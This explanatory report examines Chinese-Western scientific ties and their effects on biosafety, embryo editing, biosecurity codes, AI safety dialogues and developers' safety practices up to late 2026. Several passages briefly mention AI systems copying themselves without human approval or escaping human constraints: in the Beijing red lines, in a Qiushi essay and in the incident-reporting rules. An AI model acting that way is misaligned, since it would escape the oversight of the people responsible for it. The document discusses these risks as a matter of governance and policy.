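Staff from Wuhan trained in Lyon, and from 2013 they had exchanges with a level 4 laboratory at the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston. South China Morning Post's *Wuhan lab and web of Chinese red tape* cites a university statement that Galveston had hosted short training sessions for Wuhan staff, and that two Chinese postdoctoral researchers had stayed long enough to gain full clearance for level 4 work. Those two probably learned the most, because much of the skill in this work is tacit, such as how to handle a needle in thick gloves or what to do when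 a suit tears.

The laboratory needed more people like these two. In January 2018, American embassy officials who had met scientists at the Wuhan institute sent Washington a cable that mentioned "a serious shortage of appropriately trained technicians and investigators" to run the laboratory safely. A Washington Post opinion column, *State Department cables warned of safety issues at Wuhan lab* (2020), brought the cable to public attention, and the State Department released the text that July (CNN, 2020).

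In a copy of the cable published by Judicial Watch (2021), a conservative group that sues for government records, the remark about the shortage comes from a person whose name the government has blacked out. The officials seem to have been passing on what someone told them rather than reporting the results of an inspection, which makes the cable weaker evidence of bad practice than it first appears. But if the person worked at the institute, the remark is quite good evidence that people there knew about the shortage. The officials also wrote that the collaboration with Galveston might ease the shortage over time, so they saw the foreign tie as part of the remedy.

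The laboratory's foreign partners also had little influence on the research for which the institute is now best known. Shi Zhengli, who studies coronaviruses in bats, asked to use the level 4 laboratory for work on SARS, but China's health commission refused. The government had blacked out this part of the cable, but U.S. Right to Know's *Wuhan lab denied BSL4 access for SARS work without clear reasoning* describes a complete version. In written answers to journalists in 2020, Shi said her group had done its coronavirus research at levels 2 and 3. At level 2, researchers typically wear gloves and a coat and use a ventilated cabinet for work that might release droplets. Several foreign virologists thought this was too little protection against unfamiliar bat viruses.

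Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident.

One institute could follow different biosafety practices in different rooms. French and American partners taught people how to work in the most secure laboratory, but Chinese officials and the scientists themselves chose which experiments to do there. Galveston's statement shows who received training, but only training logs and incident records could show how those people worked after they went home.

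### The Americans who knew about the edited embryos

In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had earned his doctorate at Rice University under Michael Deem, then worked at Stanford under Stephen Quake in 2011 and 2012. He could not have learned much about editing embryos at either university, because the method he used, CRISPR, became available only in 2012, but he did consult American colleagues he had met at both.

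Several researchers in the United States learned of He Jiankui's plans before the public did. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford biologist, told him not to go ahead. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that he had spent many hours discussing gene editing with him. Hurlbut said he had come to suspect a pregnancy and had admonished him. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate in Massachusetts, objected when he heard that a woman was pregnant, but remained an adviser to He Jiankui's biotechnology company, as Choi and Marchione (2019) report in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*.

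Quake urged He Jiankui to get the necessary ethical approvals in China. When he wrote that the woman was pregnant, Quake answered, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!", according to a news report on the Center for Genetics and Society's website. Stanford later reviewed the conduct of Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut. It found that they had taken no part in the research and had expressed serious concerns about it, according to Scientific American's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement*.

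Deem's role is more contested. Science (2019) reported that he and Yu Jun, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, attended a meeting where prospective parents gave their consent. Deem's lawyers have disputed accounts of his role. A 2022 update to *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* (Williams) cited a report that he had regularly received data from the trial, which he also denies.

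He Jiankui thus had at least three American contacts who objected. Their objections may have failed to stop him because they were made in private and at different times, while other people he respected were encouraging or at least polite. None of them raised a public alarm. Porteus now wishes he had told other experts, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. American scientists had a fairly strong norm against implanting edited embryos, but no comparable norm about what to do if they heard that a colleague in another country was about to implant one.

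He Jiankui also knew the foreign rules. In March 2017 he submitted a hospital ethics statement that cited a report by the American National Academies to justify his plan. The report allowed embryo editing only under strict conditions, including the lack of a reasonable alternative. Doctors could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child, so the experiment did not meet those conditions. Someone who knows a safety norm can use its language to get a dangerous project approved.

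More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment within about a day of the news. Their reaction shows that they shared the norm, but not that they had learned it from foreigners. Since 2003, Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos intended for pregnancy. The rules carried no criminal penalty of their own, so in December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison.

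China then made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo in a woman, punishable since March 2021 by up to seven years in prison. Guidelines that the science ministry issued in 2024 also rule out clinical research that edits embryos, eggs or sperm. The scandal is a much more likely cause of these changes than foreign colleagues' advice, since Chinese researchers had already received plenty of such advice before 2018. Foreign criticism probably added to the embarrassment.

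Tougher rules have not ended dangerous experiments. In November 2026, Fierce Biotech reported that Chinese authorities had dismissed two researchers over the death of a child in a gene-editing study and barred them from government science projects. The case shows that officials will punish researchers after a patient has died, but only a record of studies that ethics committees rejected would show that the rules also prevent such experiments.

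### A code of conduct drafted in Tianjin and Baltimore

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are ten principles for preventing the misuse of biology, and the idea for them came from China. In 2016 China and Pakistan submitted a model code of conduct for biologists to a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's member states. Scholars at Tianjin University had written the code, and from January 2021 they revised it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. The drafters stayed in touch with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the InterAcademy Partnership, and took comments from scientists in more than 20 countries.

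Chinese and American drafters finished the principles within about six months, while their governments were quarrelling over the origins of COVID-19. Other countries might have dismissed a purely Chinese text as propaganda, and Beijing might have been just as suspicious of a purely American one. Joint drafting probably made the principles easier for both sides to accept.

The guidelines quickly won endorsements. Leaders of the InterAcademy Partnership signed a *Certificate of Endorsement* (2021) on 7 July. The signatories included Depei Liu, a Chinese medical scientist, and Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the American Food and Drug Administration. In September the Chinese government sent the guidelines to the United Nations with the *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2021). An international union of biochemists also endorsed them.

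The first endorsement is less impressive than it looks, because the InterAcademy Partnership had helped write the guidelines. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) also overstated how new the guidelines were when it said life scientists previously had no commonly accepted ethical standards. It lists an earlier biosecurity statement from the same network of academies among the guidelines' inspirations. Some governments, institutes and companies also already had their own codes, though many did not.

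Endorsing the guidelines requires little. They cover broad subjects such as training, responsible research and the publication of results, and the *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* page encourages scientists, institutions and governments to "incorporate elements" of them into their own rules. A university that already reviews risky experiments could support all ten guidelines without changing anything. Evidence of adoption would be a laboratory that began such reviews, or turned down an experiment, because of the guidelines. The InterAcademy Partnership has called on the states in the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse them, which would add governments to the list of supporters but would not introduce laboratory inspections.

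The drafting required Chinese and American experts to agree on what counts as misuse and who is responsible for preventing it. People who have done that may find it easier to discuss a particular dangerous experiment later, a benefit that signatures don't measure. He Jiankui's American confidants, for example, could have benefited from having a Chinese counterpart to call.

### What accidents and laws did

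The main changes in Chinese biosafety closely followed outbreaks and scandals. During the SARS outbreak, China decided to build a level 4 laboratory. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a virology institute in Beijing, infecting nine people and killing one. That November the government issued national regulations for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The legislature passed a criminal law on edited embryos after the He Jiankui affair, and a biosecurity law in October 2020, ten months into the COVID-19 pandemic.

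The SARS outbreak gave China a reason to want a level 4 laboratory, and French and American scientists supplied some of the knowledge needed to build and run one. China would very likely have built one without them, though perhaps later or less well. Foreign partners therefore probably affected how Chinese laboratories became safer more than whether they did. Much the same was true of the Soviet reactor operators who adopted peer review after Chernobyl.

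Asilomar is the main exception, because scientists there agreed to burdensome rules without an accident prompting them. Even so, American laboratories had to follow the rules mainly because the NIH made them a condition of its grants. Foreign colleagues had no such power over laboratories in Moscow or, later, in Shenzhen.

Inspections could help to separate the effect of foreign partners from that of domestic law, but a simple comparison would mislead. Suppose inspectors check whether laboratories keep complete training records. Domestic law is strict for levels 3 and 4, where 85 per cent of laboratories pass, and looser for levels 1 and 2, where 40 per cent pass. Suppose also that foreign partners make no difference at all, but that they prefer to work with advanced laboratories:

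| | Share at levels 3 and 4 | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with foreign partners | 90% | 80.5% |
| Laboratories without them | 20% | 49% |

The gap in these invented figures is more than 31 percentage points, and the law causes all of it. Inspectors would have to compare laboratories at the same containment level, and preferably check them before the partnership began.

Domestic law can also make foreign help harder to get. According to the South China Morning Post, China had rules on sharing with foreign organisations and on moving dangerous microbes before the pandemic, and the 2020 law incorporated parts of both. These rules delayed American scientists who wanted samples of the new coronavirus. Officials have good reasons to control shipments of deadly viruses, but if the approvals also discourage long visits, fewer Chinese researchers will spend enough time in a laboratory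 like Galveston's to learn how to work at level 4.

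## Have AI safety meetings between scientists changed institutions in China or the United States?

Since 2023, leading AI researchers from China and the West have met several times to discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In February 2025, some of the Chinese participants helped launch a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In September 2026, the Chinese and American governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. The scientists' meetings may have contributed to both developments, but China also had diplomatic reasons to want such an institute, and by 2026 new AI models had alarmed officials in Washington.

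### The main channels

The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first one: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The participants publish a joint statement after each meeting.

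| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Governments should register powerful models, and developers should spend a third of their research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should cross certain "red lines", such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | States should prepare for AI emergencies, and developers should show that their models will not cross the red lines |
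| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give safety assurances before releasing a model, and outsiders should be able to verify the red lines |

In an older dialogue on military AI, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has held track II meetings since 2019 with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, led by Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. In a podcast from the centre, Chinese experts discussed the danger of building AI into early-warning and command systems, the need for shared terms, and whether track II dialogue is "merely talking".

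Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, links the two research communities. It convenes discussions in China, helped write Shanghai AI Lab's safety framework, and explains Chinese policy to foreigners in a newsletter. It wants cooperation to succeed, so it may read Chinese officials a little optimistically, though it also reports what they have left undone.

The fourth channel is the International AI Safety Report, which the British government asked Bengio to lead after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it could cause harm, but doesn't recommend policies, so it mainly spreads awareness. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat on its advisory panel, Zhang was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it.

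### How China got a counterpart to the safety institutes

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. It is the most detailed account of how ideas from these meetings could have reached a Chinese institution.

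Eight organisations founded the association, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Three are academic: Tsinghua, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Three are state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other two are think tanks under the industry ministry. One of these, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little work on AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industry.

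The people who built the association had strong foreign ties. Yao had convened the IDAIS meetings, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's cabinet, had signed two of the first three statements. Yao taught at Princeton and Xue earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, but both returned to China long before anyone proposed an AI safety institute. Zeng had briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI. Fu, who announced the association's role in Paris, had met with American think tanks for years.

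The idea of a national institute came from abroad. Britain and the United States announced the first two at Bletchley, with Chinese officials and scientists present. In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject at a conference in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete for the role, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. That September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a national research network. The association launched in February 2025 at a side event of an AI summit in Paris.

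The association's founders borrowed selectively from foreign institutes. Their launch document describes those institutes' work as evaluation, research and setting standards, which closely matches the three functions Britain gave its institute. They organised the association as a network of existing bodies, as Canada, France and India had done, instead of creating a new agency.

CnAISDA lacked the British institute's powers and funding. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year, grew to more than 100 staff, and tests models itself. In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and it did not test models, although some of its members did. Its website was only in English, and its telephone number and address were Tsinghua's. Fu said the government had supported its creation, but it was unclear which part of the government had done so, or how. Its English name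 puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name puts "development" first.

China had endorsed the idea of a safety institute without adopting the main practice that goes with it. Its association had no testers and no legal powers, so it couldn't delay the release of a model.

China might well have set up a similar institution even if IDAIS had never met. Ten jurisdictions had safety institutes by the time of the Paris summit, and a country that wants a say in global rules needs someone to send to the institutes' meetings. Singer and colleagues think the government probably gave its support mainly because it wanted to take part.

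The government's wish to take part in international talks probably explains why the association exists, but it explains the association's focus on catastrophic risks less well. By early 2025 a country could join the group without focusing on those risks. When France and India announced their institutes that January, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. The Chinese founders chose to focus on catastrophic risks anyway, as Britain and the United States had at first. The founders' own beliefs probably explain that choice.

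### Two governments start talking, stop, and start again

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. China sent people from its science and industry ministries, its planning agency, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The newsletter Geopolitechs took China's choice of delegates as a sign that it cared more about its relations with the United States than about AI safety.

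*U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* reports that Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, said at the time that the real test was whether the talks would continue. They stopped, and in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that holds informal meetings with Brookings. Those meetings continued for two years without reviving the official talks.

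Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to discuss good practice and how to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warned that earlier efforts had turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or been derailed by unrelated disputes.

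On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, and the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two governments announced an agreement within a week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington.

The Chinese and U.S. governments use different names for their AI dialogue. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says the next exchange would take place "in November 2026". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the exchange would take place "by November 2026". Trump dislikes the term "artificial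 intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House told reporters that both leaders had agreed on his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. Some researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability, so an incident involving an ordinary model might later fall under the Chinese text but not the U.S. one.

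The texts are otherwise much the same. Both contain promises to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents, but neither defines an incident.

Chinese negotiators hoped to use the November AI talks with the United States to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what happens if a country fails to report one. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes these aims based on conversations with Chinese negotiators and core participants in unofficial "track II" meetings. A reporting duty with a deadline and a penalty would go well beyond what scientists have achieved by signing statements.

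On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still left out who would staff the alert channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

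Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", though the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention one. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting, according to the same BigGo article.

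It is unclear whether officials held the promised November session of the dialogue. Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention one, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. The known results are therefore limited to what the leaders said to each other and do not include a working procedure for reporting an accident.

### Did the scientists' wording reach official documents?

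If the meetings influenced governments, some of the scientists' language might turn up in official documents. How much this proves depends on how unusual the language is:

odds of influence after seeing a match = odds before × P(match if influence) / P(match if no influence)

Suppose the odds of influence are even to begin with. A common phrase such as "safe and controllable" might appear in 60 per cent of documents whose drafters had learned from the meetings and in 40 per cent of the rest. Finding it raises the probability of influence only from 50 to 60 per cent. If a rarer phrase appears in 20 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second, finding it raises the probability to 91 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

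The closest match is in CnAISDA's launch document. Scientists meeting in Venice had called for more scientific consensus on risks and red lines, and for "early-warning thresholds", or levels of ability at which a model comes close to crossing a red line. Five months later, CnAISDA called for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The pairing is distinctive, so the founders very probably took it from Venice. However, Yao had helped to lead both groups, so the match may only show that he and his colleagues were repeating their own ideas.

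The association's Chinese text is also weaker. It calls for warnings about catastrophic AI systems but leaves out the word "thresholds", so it gives no measurable standard that a developer could fail to meet.

A second piece of evidence comes from people outside the meetings. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a framework for AI safety governance. According to Concordia AI, experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, later wrote a commentary on the framework that quoted the Venice meeting's warnings. It appeared in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body. So at least some people who interpret official policy had read the scientists' statement and thought it worth citing. But the framework itself was published within days of the Venice meeting, too soon to have drawn on it.

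Xi's phrase in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control need not have come from any of these meetings, although it looks like another match. In 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting, China's science ministry published ethical norms that called for ensuring that "AI is always under human control". Xue chaired the advisory body that wrote them, and he or other Chinese experts may still have influenced Xi's wording at home.

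It is harder to tell whether scientists' meetings influenced China's national emergency plan. In February 2025 the government published a new version that told officials to monitor AI safety along with animal epidemics and financial trouble. In September 2024, scientists meeting in Venice had asked states to prepare for AI emergencies. But the party leadership had already set the goal of a system for supervising AI safety that July, in a passage about public safety that also covered pandemics. The emergency plan could have followed from that decision alone.

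The Brookings and Tsinghua experts spent years discussing military AI, and in November 2024 the two governments agreed to limit AI's role in controlling nuclear weapons. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* mentions this agreement. The American government had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, so if the experts influenced the agreement, they more likely helped to persuade China to make the promise too. But a nuclear power is unlikely to need foreign academics to recognize the danger of letting a computer start a war.

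In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Yao had been giving similar warnings for years. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species and said that humans would be eliminated if they did nothing. The essay shows that this view had become acceptable in a journal for party officials, but by then anyone who followed AI news could have reached it without listening to Yao.

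### New models, party politics and prestige

The timing suggests that the meetings alone did not revive the official talks. Scientists met in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, but the governments did not resume their talks after either meeting. By May 2026, the technology had changed. *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy, credits Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, with putting AI safety "suddenly back on the bilateral agenda". That summer the American government pressed Anthropic to switch off access to two of its models after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

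However, a shock and an expert network can work together. In Haas's theory of epistemic communities, officials turn to experts when a crisis leaves them unsure what to do. If that happened here, the scientists' meetings would have had little effect until 2026, when officials needed an agenda quickly. Tsinghua researchers had already published a list of possible topics after Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to hold talks, which CSIS translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. Concordia AI reports that in January 2026 Zhao Hai, a scholar at a state research academy, publicly called for the official talks to resume. The leaders agreed to resume them four months later.

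The agenda they chose is not distinctive enough to show whether the scientists' meetings influenced it. Airlines and nuclear operators already report incidents, so an official could propose an alert system for AI without having read the Venice statement. An official list of red lines that matched the one from Beijing would be better evidence, because such a proposal is more unusual.

Chinese leaders also have domestic reasons to care about AI safety. The Communist Party wants to control what people read, and its early AI rules dealt mainly with politically sensitive content. In February 2025 a meeting of the Politburo, the party's top leaders, placed AI risks under public security, together with disasters and unsafe food. In April the Politburo called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Both instructions were for Chinese officials, so they are hard to explain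 as gestures for foreigners. The party's wish to prevent disorder explains them at least as well as the influence of scientists such as Bengio.

Diplomatic advantage explains more of what China does abroad. It sent a vice minister to the Bletchley summit but a vice premier to Paris, where it signed the final statement and the United States and Britain did not. China could appear responsible in Paris without restricting any Chinese company. Rivalry also affects how each side explains the talks. According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators thought the United States had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race.

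### Do the meetings only gather people who already agree?

Sceptics doubt that such meetings change anyone's mind, because scientists who attend a meeting on AI catastrophe were probably worried about it already. The Chinese record mostly supports the sceptics. Chinese experts were discussing catastrophic risks by the late 2010s, Fu led the drafting of principles for safe and controllable AI in 2019, and Xue's committee wrote its norms in 2021. All of this came before the first IDAIS meeting, although Fu at least was meeting American experts by then.

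But people who already hold a view may still need help promoting it. Singer and colleagues argue that prominent Chinese scientists made AI safety a legitimate subject for policy at home by taking part in foreign summits and signing international statements. A professor who has attended a foreign summit may find it easier to get a minister's attention. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the meetings would have strengthened existing norm entrepreneurs rather than creating new ones.

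This is plausible, and the association is fairly good evidence for it, because its founders used their standing abroad to gain an official platform. But it is hard to test, because Yao already had plenty of standing as China's only Turing Award winner, and Xi had publicly praised his scientific work. A better test would compare scientists who attended the meetings with equally eminent Chinese scientists who worried about AI but did not attend. If officials consulted both groups equally often, the meetings added little.

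Experts on the two sides also disagree more than the sceptics acknowledge. Bengio has warned that publishing powerful models openly could lead to a catastrophe. When Fu announced the association, she argued against him. She said that open models may be easier to misuse, but outsiders can find their faults more easily. China has many of the leading open models, so her argument suited its companies. She could accept the general danger and still reject limits on open release, which would be expensive for China.

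Organisers can reduce the selection problem by inviting people who are not yet convinced. Persuading one sceptical executive at a Chinese AI company might matter more than a fifth statement signed by the same professors. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* advises organisers to avoid bias for or against either country and to seek non-partisan funding, so that they don't put off potential participants.

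### What changed in the United States

The meetings have changed American institutions less than Chinese ones. The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within days of the first IDAIS statement, so the government must already have been planning it. British officials and American companies had far more contact with the institute's founders than Chinese scientists did.

American policy then moved in the opposite direction while the meetings continued. In January 2025 Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI, and the first director of the US AI Safety Institute left soon afterwards. At the Paris summit Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept many of its functions.

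By late 2026 the same administration wanted to swap testing methods with China. Sheehan and other American experts who know China well had recommended this kind of exchange, so Bessent or his staff may have taken the idea from them. But officials also had an obvious reason of their own to want better tests, because a new model had just upset their assumptions about hacking. Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

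Access to government may explain part of the difference between the two countries. Xue advises China's cabinet, and the universities and laboratories behind CnAISDA answer to the state. The American participants are mostly professors and former officials, who have to compete with companies for the government's attention and can lose their influence after an election. Evangelista saw a similar contrast in the Cold War, though he doubts that it extends to China.

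American export controls also make it harder to work with CnAISDA. The Beijing Academy of AI, one of its eight founders, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the academy. An American official would need legal advice on what the two sides could share before running a joint safety test.

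## Do AI developers in the two countries follow similar safety practices, and did research ties cause it?

American developers disclose much more about how they test and control dangerous models than Chinese developers do. The two countries' public promises are more alike, and some Chinese commitments repeat foreign wording almost exactly. Contact between researchers may have helped one Chinese institute write a full safety framework, but it explains little of the difference between companies.

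### What nine developers had done by June 2026

The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index uses evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff collected facts on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them within each area and then across the six.

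| Developer | Score (0–4.3) | Published safety framework | Published tests for dangerous abilities | Outside tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 0.88 | No | No | None commissioned |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No | None disclosed |
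| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | Some | None disclosed |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No | None disclosed |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No | None disclosed |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. The American group includes Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London but an American owner. Nationality is far from a full explanation of the scores, though. Zhipu and Alibaba, both Chinese, scored higher than Elon Musk's xAI, and the French company Mistral came last.

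The scores depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and the institute has to assume their official reports are true. It also sent each company a survey. Zhipu answered, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The grades for each area suggest that the overall gap is partly a gap in what companies publish. In risk assessment, which depends on published tests, the American companies average about 1.8 and the Chinese companies 0. In current harms, which depends partly on how models perform in safety tests designed by outsiders, the averages are about 1.5 and 1.4. These similar averages don't prove that Chinese models are nearly as safe, because the current harms grade also counts lawsuits and known incidents, and American companies may have more of both since they have more users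 and face American courts.

The reviewers' own views could also affect the scores. One of the seven, Stuart Russell, helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety and might score a company harshly if it ignores catastrophic risks. However, leaving out the existential safety area would not close the gap between the two countries.

Anthropic and Zhipu both ran CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software, but they used the results differently. Anthropic used them to judge whether its Claude Opus 4.7 model would be dangerous in the hands of hackers. Zhipu reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2 per cent, but the Future of Life Institute did not count this as risk assessment. Although Zhipu had the safety technology, it published no judgement about whether the score made the model too dangerous to release.

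American companies are also ahead on outside testing. Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.7 to the British government's AI Security Institute, and OpenAI let British and American government testers and several private groups examine GPT-5.5. Chinese models may get more outside testing than the companies' documents show. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a testing programme at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

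Even the leading American companies fall short of compliance that outsiders can check. None of the nine companies disclosed an independent review of its own safety tests. OpenAI said its staff were using the model widely before outsiders finished testing it. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisers, and Google DeepMind has not made clear who could stop a release that its executives want.

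Incident reporting is harder to compare because the two countries require companies to report different things. California gives developers of advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. OpenAI nevertheless told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body. Chinese rules from 2023 require developers to report illegal content and users' misuse to the authorities, so a developer could comply without having any procedure for a model that escapes human control.

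The index may already understate what Chinese companies do. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on the ability of Moonshot's Kimi models to help with cyberattacks. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems before everyone has the model, so Zhipu's could be the start of real adoption. The evidence would be stronger if Zhipu also said which test results would make it stop.

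### From Seoul to Beijing to Shanghai

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic version of the promises that companies had made at Seoul that May. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds similar and sometimes identical language in the two texts and concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

In both texts, companies promise to look for severe threats through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also promise to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to set up safety teams or procedures. The Chinese text has more detailed promises on data and infrastructure security, and adds a promise to take precautions with open-source models, which many Chinese companies publish. According to Concordia AI, it also adds research on the safety of AI agents and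 robots.

The most important omission from the Chinese commitments was red lines. At Seoul, companies agreed to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. Without a red line, a company can find in testing that a model is dangerous and release it without breaking its commitments. Singer suggests that the Chinese government did not want to appear to be restricting the industry after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage.

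To put the Chinese commitments into practice, CAICT asked the companies to explain by 15 March 2025 how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for safety tests. It also pointed them to the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged them to share their own methods for evaluating risk. In July the companies renewed the commitments under the China AI Safety and Development Association, with slightly more emphasis on catastrophic risks. DeepSeek did not take part in the renewal, according to AI Frontiers. The same industry alliance later persuaded 13 Chinese companies to sign commitments on AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

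Shanghai AI Lab went much further in the framework it published with Concordia AI that July. The lab restored the red lines that the industry commitments had left out, and called for suspending the development or release of any model that crossed one. It also added "yellow lines", which mark the point where a model needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release. These resemble the "early-warning thresholds" that Chinese and Western scientists had called for in Venice ten months earlier.

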